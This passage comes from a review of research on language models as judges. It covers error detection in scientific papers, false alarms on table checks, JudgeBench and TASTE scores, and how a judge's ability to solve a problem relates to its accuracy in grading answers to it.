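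Among the ten models in the full test, o3 had both the highest detection rate and the highest share of correct flags, so it did not lead simply by flagging more. But its verdicts varied from run to run. It found 18% of the errors in a typical single run and 38% when the researchers pooled four runs. Its detection rate varied even more by type of error. Over four runs, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated or manipulated figures. GPT-4.1, which found under 5% of the equation errors, caught 44% of the faulty figures.

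Later systems have done much better on SPOT's mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested a Google system for checking manuscripts on 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs, all from mathematics and computer science papers. The system found 26 of them, or 90%, and a single call to a language model found more than half. These figures aren't directly comparable to o3's 21%, which covers all fields and kinds of error. The closest comparison is the 63% that o3 reached over four runs. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, which a reader would have to check, and newer models may have seen the withdrawal notices of some of these papers in training.

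The other large test does use planted errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) took papers accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list each paper's main claims, then alter the text so that one claim no longer held. The final set has 713 altered papers with one planted error each. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted 448 of the errors and GPT-5 265, sometimes in different copies of the same paper. Human reviewers checked 118 of the errors and accepted 110 as real scientific errors.

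Each judge could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance.

| Judge | Error among first 3 passages | Error among first 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% | 39% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 16% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 20% |

Judges detected more errors when they were allowed more guesses. GPT-5's detection rate doubled when the limit rose from three passages to ten, but most of the passages a reader would then have to check won't contain the planted error. The scoring rule didn't penalize wrong guesses, so it favored judges that used every guess allowed.

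The low scores also reflect how the researchers chose the errors. They removed errors that the model planting them rated as too easy, then asked a fresh copy of the same model to find the rest and discarded every error it found. This second step removed 726 of the 1,358 remaining GPT-5 errors and 1,411 of the 2,971 remaining Gemini errors. Each model therefore found about half of the moderately hard errors it had planted, though it had the advantage of being told that one claim in the paper was broken. The published scores cover only errors that the model that planted them missed. This may have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in particular, because it had already missed 448 of the 713 errors once.

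### False alarms on tables known to be correct

Most of these tests rely on people to confirm that the sound texts contain no errors. In *The false positive problem*, Billa, Hu and Agarwal (2026) avoided this by constructing material that is correct by design. They work for Reducto, which sells software for extracting tables and text from documents. The company has an interest in the result, because judges that report nonexistent errors make such software look worse than it is.

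The researchers converted tables from public documents into HTML, the code behind web pages, and then drew a new image from that code. The image and code therefore matched even if the software had made mistakes in converting the original document. They produced 538 pairs and made a copy of each with one error in the code: a changed number, two swapped letters, a missing row, or a row wrongly set in bold and italics. Seven recent models judged whether the code's content, structure and formatting matched the image.

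No model was best at both catching errors and avoiding false alarms on clean tables. Billa and colleagues recommend Claude Opus 4.8 where false alarms are a serious problem and Google's Gemini where a missed error is worse than extra false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol raised more than twice as many false alarms on the clean tables as Claude Opus 4.8. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna raised relatively few but had trouble finding the planted errors. In one table, someone had added emphasis to every cell containing letters, and Luna's response described that emphasis as faithful to the image.

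Some false alarms came from judges reading what a text should contain instead of what it does contain. One image showed the misprint "Pre-Primany", which the HTML reproduced exactly. Claude Opus 4.8 and four GPT models rejected the HTML on the grounds that the image read "Pre-Primary". The same mistake could make a judge miss a planted misspelling. Billa and colleagues advise operators to ask about content, structure and formatting in separate calls and to supply a reference where possible. They report that this reduced false alarms in their work.

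### Which planted errors newer judges catch

Newer judges catch most errors that they can check against nearby text. The clearest case is a swapped number or reversed operator in a known step, where o4-mini catches over 90% of errors with a false alarm rate of about 10%. GPT-4-Turbo already caught most miscopied numbers in 2024. Newer judges also catch most flawed solutions to medical questions and theorem problems when they don't have to explain why they rejected the solution. They may now catch most errors in the equations and proofs of scientific papers too, but the evidence is limited to 29 errors and has no false alarm rate.

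Judges still miss many errors that leave a text looking complete and reasonable. They give high marks to solutions with most of the middle steps removed, and they overlook bad arguments for correct conclusions. When Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of formal proofs that differed by one tiny change, it failed to consistently prefer the valid proof in more than half of the pairs. Judges also struggle to find errors at unknown locations in long papers, where false alarms limit their usefulness as much as missed errors do.

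## Choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes that models make on their own. JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues released in October 2024, uses natural mistakes instead. Each of its 350 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model to the same question, and the judge has to pick the correct one. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, picked correctly in little more than half of the pairs. The best models of late 2026 do so in well over 90%. However, models of the same generation are little better than guessing at predicting which of two research proposals an expert prefers.

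### How JudgeBench works

Tan and colleagues started with hard questions whose answers a program can check: exam questions in 14 college subjects from the MMLU-Pro dataset, logic puzzles and competition mathematics from LiveBench, and programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and an automatic checker marked every attempt.

The researchers then kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. They reasoned that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Of 1,400 exam questions, 347 passed this filter, and the researchers randomly picked 11 from each subject.

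Taking both answers from one model also removes some shortcuts for the judge. Models differ in style, so a judge comparing answers from two models could favour the more familiar style without checking either answer. In JudgeBench, the correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so length is almost no help in identifying the correct one.

Judges could also have used formatting as a shortcut. The exam instructions told GPT-4o to write its chosen letter five times in a row. In one case it correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi", and the checker marked the answer wrong. A judge might have rejected that answer for its formatting without finding any error in substance. The researchers therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each answer with the answer key for all questions except the programming ones, and they discarded the answers on which the two checks disagreed.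 The checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's exam answers.

The final set has 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Judges see each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

### Scores from 2024 and early 2025

Tan and colleagues tried two main prompts. With the plain one, the judge must pick the better answer without explaining why. With the fuller one, from the public leaderboard Arena-Hard, the judge must first write its own answer, then compare both answers with it and correct any mistakes. All rows below except the first use the fuller prompt. The last four rows are for OpenAI reasoning models, and o3-mini's reasoning effort can be adjusted.

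| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44% | 48% | 66% | 62% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 66% | 80% | 86% | 86% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63% | 69% | 84% | 83% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62% | 87% | 86% | 93% | 76.6% |
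| o3-mini, high effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 80.9% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 40.9% with 8 billion parameters, 52.3% with 70 billion and 56.9% with 405 billion. The reasoning models, including o3-mini at its lowest setting, scored higher than all three.

Knowledge remained the reasoning models' weakest category. At high effort, o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 40 percentage points on coding and 36 on reasoning, but by 17 on knowledge. Its lead on mathematics was only 12.5 points, but GPT-4o had already scored 75% there. Knowledge may lag because a judge can rework a puzzle or trace a program step by step, but it is hard to recover a missing fact by thinking longer. GPT-4-Turbo showed a similar divide on the FBI benchmark.

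### What a score near chance meant

On these pairs, GPT-4o and many other strong models were only slightly better than random guessing, as Tan and colleagues reported. But the filter had removed the three-quarters of exam questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, leaving only questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. With the same prompt and scoring rule, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice on 79.5% of pairs from MT-Bench. It was right on 91% of the ordinary pairs in LLMBar, a test of whether judges notice that an answer ignores its instructions.

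The result still matters in practice because developers often sample several answers from a model and let a judge choose the best. The judge's choice affects correctness only when some of the answers are right and others are wrong, and JudgeBench selects questions of this kind.

A judge can score near 50% and still do better than guessing, because contradictory verdicts count against it as well as wrong ones. Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge, a version of Llama 3.1 trained for judging, scored 57.4%. It contradicted itself on 18.3% of the pairs and chose the wrong answer in both orders on the other 24.3%. When it stuck to one answer, it was right 70% of the time. A judge that contradicted itself as often but otherwise guessed would have scored about 41%, so Skywork's judge was clearly better than guessing.

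Some very low scores had little to do with how well the judge checked answers. PandaLM, an early judge trained on human preferences, scored 13.1% mainly because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 comparisons.

GPT-4o's weakness on knowledge was not due to the small sample. When the researchers expanded that part of the test from 154 pairs to 770, GPT-4o's score fell from 50.7% to 46.5%. The six models they retested stayed in the same order.

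### Pairs made from the judge's own answers

GPT-4o wrote every answer in the main set, which puts it at a disadvantage as a judge. The set includes only questions that GPT-4o got wrong at least once, and other models may find these questions easy. To measure this bias, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

| Judge | GPT-4o's answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers |
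|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

All five judges did worse on the second set, so its pairs are harder in general. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 19.5 points and fell from first place to third, while the others lost an average of under 4 points. The second set contains a larger share of knowledge questions, but if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had kept its accuracy in each subject, this would have lowered its score by only about half a point.

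The fall may mean that a judge favours its own mistakes. It could also occur because a model that is unsure of an answer when it solves a problem is likely to be unsure again when it judges, whoever wrote the text. In either case, a ranking of judges depends on which model supplied the answers, and GPT-4o probably ranks too low on the main set.

The bias also affects common uses of judge models, such as when a model picks the best of its own attempts or supplies the reward for its own training. The verdicts that matter in these cases are on questions the model answers inconsistently, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 44.8% is a better guide to its reliability there than its 64.3%.

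### Scores in 2026

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports the newest scores on the full main set. It compares ordinary judge models with "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The ordinary judges gave a verdict and a probability without an explanation, although two of them could reason first.

| Judge | JudgeBench, main set |
|---|---|
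| Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without thinking | 70.1% |

These scores are not directly comparable with the older ones. Subramanian averaged the results over the two orders, so a judge that changes its answer when the order changes can still get credit. This can make a large difference for an inconsistent judge, such as Skywork's model, which scores 57.4% under the older rule but averages 66.6% over the two orders. The difference is probably smaller for judges that are right about 94% of the time.

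Neither the change in scoring rule nor longer reasoning fully explains the improvement since 2024. GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4%, while GPT-4o with the plain prompt scored 50.9%. The conditions were nearly the same, since neither model could write anything before its verdict. Even if the change in scoring rule accounts for ten or fifteen points of the gap, the newer model is far better at recognising the correct answer.

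Claude Opus 5.5 must also have improved on knowledge pairs, where o3-mini remained weak. It got about 19 of the 350 pairs wrong. Even if all 19 were knowledge pairs, it would have judged 88% of that category correctly, compared with 68% for o3-mini at high effort.

The cheaper judges scored much lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%, and the fourteen decision models ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%. When Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer for each question and asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it, eleven of the fourteen scored between 90% and 94%. So most of them could compare a response with a reliable answer but could not always work out that answer themselves.

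Stronger judges and judges that use reasoning also do better when choosing among more than two answers. In another test, Subramanian had judges rate sixteen answers to each of 180 questions with a single correct answer, then checked whether the highest-rated one was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the highest rating to a correct answer in 94.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning did so in 91.2%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 74.4%, about the same as Claude Haiku 5.5.

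Large open models vary just as widely. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how judges weigh different qualities of an answer, reports accuracy on JudgeBench of 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures cover 154 pairs, a quarter of the 617 used in the study. The 617 evidently come from both the GPT-4o and the Claude sets. Each judge gave its overall verdict on each pair with the answers in one order only. With 154 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points for Kimi-K3 and 7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so chance can't explain the difference. However, unreadable verdicts counted as errors, which may explain part of it.

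Across all 11,765 test pairs in the same study, the two models were only three points apart, at 72.7% and 69.8%. The labels for about three-quarters of those pairs came from human or AI preferences. An operator who chose between the models by their agreement with preferences would miss most of the difference in how well they recognise a correct answer.

### Wrong labels and familiar questions

As scores approach 100%, mistakes in the labels matter more. JudgeBench takes its labels from the answer keys of its source datasets, so it inherits any mistakes in them. A few wrong labels would hardly have changed GPT-4o's score. But Claude Opus 5.5 chose differently from the label on only about 19 pairs, and someone would have to recheck those pairs to find out whether the judge or the key is wrong.

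The labels also cover only the final answer, so GPT-4o's answer counts as correct even if it reached the right option through faulty reasoning. JudgeBench therefore doesn't show whether judges notice bad arguments for correct conclusions. The judges tested by Recchia and colleagues often missed such arguments.

Newer models may also have seen the JudgeBench material during training. To reduce this risk, Tan and colleagues (2024) used LiveBench, which adds new questions every month, and LiveCodeBench, which has a similar aim. But the JudgeBench pairs are fixed and have been public for two years. Exposure during training may have raised scores on RewardBench, an older test. The best models scored up to 97% on its mathematics and coding parts, and Tan and colleagues think this is probably because developers now often train on the data behind it.

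Judge models still have more room to improve on the pairs made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Subramanian ran four of the strongest decision models on these pairs, and the models scored between 73.7% and 78.3%, compared with 81.1% to 84.6% on the main set.

### Research proposals, where judges are still near chance

JudgeBench works only for questions with a checkable answer. Many important judgments don't have one, such as which of two research projects is more worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

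Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four researchers rated each question's proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues selected pairs of proposals where one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate human performance, they compared each preference with the scores of researchers who had rated the same proposals but not taken part in that discussion. These researchers agreed 77% of the time.

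Baig and colleagues showed the models each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between about 41% and 60%. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored narrowly above the range that guessing could produce. All three versions of GPT-5.6 tested were within that range, although GPT-5.6 with reasoning picks the correct answer in 93% of JudgeBench pairs.

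More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. It was the only one of five models that improved with more effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

Models that are strong at other tasks did not always score better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place them among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

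A low score can mean that a model is applying a different standard from the researchers. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the research question, but the models often judged by that anyway. This criterion seemed to drive 42% of the models' explanations when both proposals in a pair addressed the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs.

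Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the questions differed. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18. A model that couldn't tell the proposals apart would have agreed on about half. Fable 5 seems to have distinguished between them and usually chosen the one that the researchers liked less, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

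### How an expert's preference differs from a correct answer

In JudgeBench, an answer key or a program decides which answer is correct, whereas each label in TASTE is one researcher's confident opinion. Nobody carried out the projects to see which produced better research, so a model that picked the more fruitful project would be marked wrong if the researcher had preferred the other one.

The highest score that a model could reasonably reach is therefore unclear. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently identifies it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at a rate of q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 77% gives a q of about 0.87. A judge that always identified the better proposal would then match only about 87% of the labels, and one that matched 60% of the labels would identify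 the better proposal in about 64% of pairs. On these assumptions, the best model is still far behind the researchers.

The human figure is uncertain because Baig and colleagues could check only 85 of the pairs this way, and they often had to combine scores from two people who had each rated one of the proposals. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement.

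They also selected the pairs for agreement. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Counting only strongly confident preferences after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to clear cases, and researchers would agree less often on an ordinary pair of proposals.

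The researchers also had only 90 minutes to rate the fifteen proposals for five questions, about six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for the humans or the models to form a considered opinion.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or information could correct these problems. In 23% of cases, the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Experiments could eventually show which predictions were right, but the question of how to weigh these criteria may have no correct answer for a judge to find.

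## Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

There are two conflicting expectations about how well a model should judge answers to a question that has a correct answer. One is that checking an answer should be easier than finding it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument about chains of deductions. A solver has to find a chain that leads from the question to the answer, while a checker only has to confirm that each link is valid.

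The other expectation is that a judge without a reference answer can often compare a response only with its own attempt at the problem. If a response says only that a company was founded in 1987, it has no steps to check, so the judge has to know the year. If most judging works this way, a model will be a poor judge of the kinds of problems it has trouble solving.

### Solving and judging the same questions

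Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. They compared each model's accuracy at answering the questions with its swap-consistent accuracy at judging the pairs. When judging, the models used the fuller prompt, which includes an instruction to write their own answer first.

| Model | All questions: solver / judge | Maths: solver / judge | Coding: solver / judge |
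|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 68% / 70% | 67% / 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

The maths solver figure given here for Llama 3.1 405B is the one the paper lists under reasoning. The paper appears to have swapped the maths and reasoning figures, because they correspond to whole numbers of questions only when switched back.

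Three of the four models had an overall judging accuracy within about two points of their solving accuracy, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But every model was more accurate as a judge than as a solver in mathematics and less accurate as a judge in coding, a difference the overall scores don't show.

A judge can spot a mistake in a written maths solution without having solved the problem, because the solution shows its steps. But a faulty program can look sound, so the judge has to trace how it handles unusual inputs, whereas the solver only has to write one program using a method it knows. Judges can overcome this disadvantage, since o3-mini at high effort judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

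### What re-solving alone would predict

Equal scores on judging and solving do not mean that the two tasks are equally hard. A judge that flips a coin for each order of the two answers gets 25% of the pairs right, while a solver that guesses on a ten-option question is right 10% of the time. A judge should therefore outscore the solver even if it learns nothing from reading the two answers.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that a judge picks the correct answer in both orders whenever it can solve the question, and otherwise flips a coin in each order. If its solver accuracy is s, then:

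swap-consistent accuracy = s + (1 − s)/4

For GPT-4o, the predicted score is 0.546 + 0.454/4, or about 66%, but the observed score was 57%. The other three judges also scored 8 to 11 points below their predicted scores.

The assumption that a model either can or cannot solve a question is questionable, since GPT-4o answered these questions inconsistently, which is why Tan and colleagues chose them. Suppose instead that the judge makes a fresh attempt in each order, succeeds with probability s, and guesses when it fails. It is then right in a given order with probability s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2, and in both with probability ((1 + s)/2)².

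| Judge | Predicted if solving is stable | Predicted with a fresh attempt in each order | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 68% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 49% | 47% |

The second formula's predictions come within 2 to 5 points of every judge's score, so unstable solving could explain much of the shortfall. However, the formula treats all questions as equally hard for the model. If the model always solves some questions and never solves others, the prediction moves back towards that of the first formula.

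The coin flip is also an assumption. A judge that always picks the first answer when it cannot solve the problem gets no credit for those pairs, and its score falls to s. The same happens if the judge's own wrong answer matches the wrong answer in the pair, because it then picks that answer in both orders. The overall scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

The model's predictions were too low for two judges in mathematics and too high for all four in coding. In mathematics, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the first formula by 6 and 11 points, so they seem to have gained something from reading the answers. In coding, all four judges fell at least 16 points short of even the second formula, so they evidently failed to use a skill they had as solvers.

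### The same idea for single answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a similar model for judges that accept or reject one answer. The judge works out its own answer, which is correct with probability c, and accepts the response only if the two match. It therefore accepts a correct response with probability c. It accepts a wrong response only if it has made the same mistake. If there are k possible answers and the judge's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, this happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The result is:

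balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

With four options and c at 0.6, the judge accepts 60% of correct responses and 13% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.73. If c is only 1/k, the rate expected from guessing, balanced accuracy is 0.5. Balanced accuracy is also lower when the judge and the answering model tend to make the same mistakes.

The researchers tested the prediction by having Claude Sonnet judge answers from the smaller Claude Haiku. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet solved 27%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Given a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the correct one higher about 49% of the time, with ties counting as half. On factual questions, it solved 57% and scored the correct answer higher about 74% of the time. The formula's upper limits for these rankings are 54% on the mathematics and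 78% on the factual questions. These figures come from only a few hundred answers per task, but four judges from other model families also did much better on the factual questions than on the mathematics.

### Judging questions that the judge gets wrong

An average score doesn't show which questions a judge gets wrong, so *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared solving and judging question by question. Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench after rewriting the reference answers, because 15 of the 40 written by GPT-4 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

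Six models answered the questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses. The markers were told to fail a response if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges, and the researchers grouped each judge's verdicts by whether that judge had answered the question correctly.

The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the human verdicts when they had no reference answer. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

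| Judge | Pairs: judge solved it / did not | Single answers: judge solved it / did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.13 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.48 / 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.18 |

Agreement was lower on the unsolved questions for every judge in both formats. When judging single answers, no judge did much better than chance on the questions it had got wrong.

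GPT-4o's agreement on the unsolved pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when Krumdick and colleagues gave it an expert's answer as a reference, but fell to 0.16 when the reference was its own answer. The questions and responses were the same each time, so the difference came from whether the judge had a correct answer to compare them with. Question difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the low agreement on these pairs.

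### Holding the answer's correctness fixed

A judge can also seem to do better on questions it can solve because other models get those questions right more often too. Suppose a judge accepts every answer without checking it. If the models it judges are right on 80% of the questions it can solve and 30% of the others, its verdicts will be right at the same rates.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found signs that models judge less accurately when they cannot answer the question themselves. They had 11 judge models answer questions from 21 tasks, then accept or reject answers from three weaker models. On the MMLU-Pro exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score as a judge was 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on those it had not. But all 11 judges accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average, and this leniency raises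 F1 scores most on easy questions, where more of the answers are correct.

The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together once a third is held fixed. For each question, G records whether the judge solved it, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer under review was correct. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation is:

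r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

A value of 0 means that solving the question has no remaining linear relationship with judging it correctly.

| Task | Lowest of 11 judges | Highest of 11 judges |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Writing (MT-Bench) | 0.12 | 0.46 |

Of these 33 correlations, 25 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to solve problems.

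That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a judge solves three-quarters of the questions and gives the right verdict on three-quarters of the answers. An ordinary correlation of 0.28 would then mean it is right on 82% of the questions it solves and 54% of the others, a large difference in practice. The low values in school maths are also hard to interpret, because the best models solved almost every question and left few failures to compare.

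These judges usually did better on correct answers than on wrong ones, whether or not they had solved the question. A judge that fails to solve a question therefore tends to miss errors more than it rejects correct answers. The judges can't have been only comparing answers with their own, because a judge that did so would reject correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Judges that solved a question still missed errors in answers to it. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% on wrong answers to exam questions they had solved.

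The link between solving and judging also depends on the instructions. When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. On the exam questions, this improved the verdicts only for judges that solved more than half of them. A weaker solver would mark correct answers wrong because they differed from its own wrong answers.

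### Judges that choose their own wrong answers

When a model judges its own answer, it can repeat the mistake it made in solving the problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. The models that solved problems more accurately also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in coding.

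These correlations probably overstate the link between solving and judging, because one answer in every pair was the judge's own. A judge that always picked its own answer would be right more often as it got better at solving the problems, even if it never checked either answer.

Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest solver among the judges, often preferred its own answer even when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. It did so in 86% of these cases in mathematics and 73% in factual knowledge. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often. Judges did this less when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

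A judge might choose its own wrong answer because it favours its own text or because it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning on average, and other models' wrong answers 34%. This comparison covers only 20 questions, but the researchers ran similar tests on 16 models and nine datasets. On average, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained when the wrong answer came from another model.

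Most of the effect therefore arises because judges struggle to grade an answer to a question they cannot solve, whoever wrote the answer. The rest is a real preference for their own answers. This preference was clearest on multiple-choice knowledge questions, where it remained statistically significant for 7 of 11 models.

Recent models also rate their own answers highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. A judge that compares every answer with what it would have written would favour its own answer even if it did not recognise it.

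### Whether better solving causes better judging

Krumdick and colleagues' experiment with reference answers is good evidence that judges give better verdicts when they have the correct answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that grading became much less reliable, because judges disregarded the reference they were told to use and relied on their own knowledge.

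Training a model to solve more problems does not necessarily make it a better judge. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models either to solve maths problems or to judge their own solutions. They tested how accurately each model judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
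|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to solve problems improved judging in the largest model, barely changed it in the smallest and made it worse in the middle one. Training them to judge improved judging in all three, and they then solved problems about as well as the models trained to solve. Although the two skills are linked, better solving does not guarantee better judging, at least in models this small.

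A judge does not always need to solve the whole problem. *Competence, Not Accuracy* limits its formula to questions with a single answer, because a judge may be able to check units, a boundary condition or one step of a proof without a full solution. Such checks can help a lot with proofs. In Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Hard2Verify*, experts marked every step of AI-written solutions to recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, but reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78 when judging whole solutions by three leading models. A judge with the same 6% solver accuracy that could only compare final results with its own would reach about 0.53.

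Factual questions offer fewer such checks. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, none of Tan and colleagues' four judges did better than the first formula predicts for a judge that relies on its own answer and otherwise guesses.

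## What longer reasoning adds

Before giving its verdict, a reasoning judge may solve the question itself, check an answer step by step, or look for the point where two answers diverge. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from JudgeBench, where the question is how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. With reasoning off, a small Qwen3 judge chose the answer with the fuller explanation, which contained a miscount. With reasoning on, the same model counted seven multiples of 7, added one for the second factor of 7 in 49 to get eight, and chose the correct answer.

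Longer reasoning can correct a miss like this because the judge has all the information it needs, but it can't supply missing evidence. When Ghafouri showed judges only an agent's final answer, the judges could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they also rejected 56% of the correct records.

Reasoning can't reliably supply a missing fact either. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge picked the correct response without reasoning, but with reasoning it settled on the wrong option and preferred the response that chose that option. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to irrelevant considerations, but a mistaken belief about the answer would have the same effect.

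A judge that works out its own answer first can also repeat its own mistake when grading. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a time-interval task that an expensive judge solved in one of three attempts and a cheaper judge solved every time. The expensive judge praised a bug that reflected its own misunderstanding. Making judges commit to an answer before reading the response helped on this task but backfired on one that neither judge could solve.

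### Comparing a model with itself

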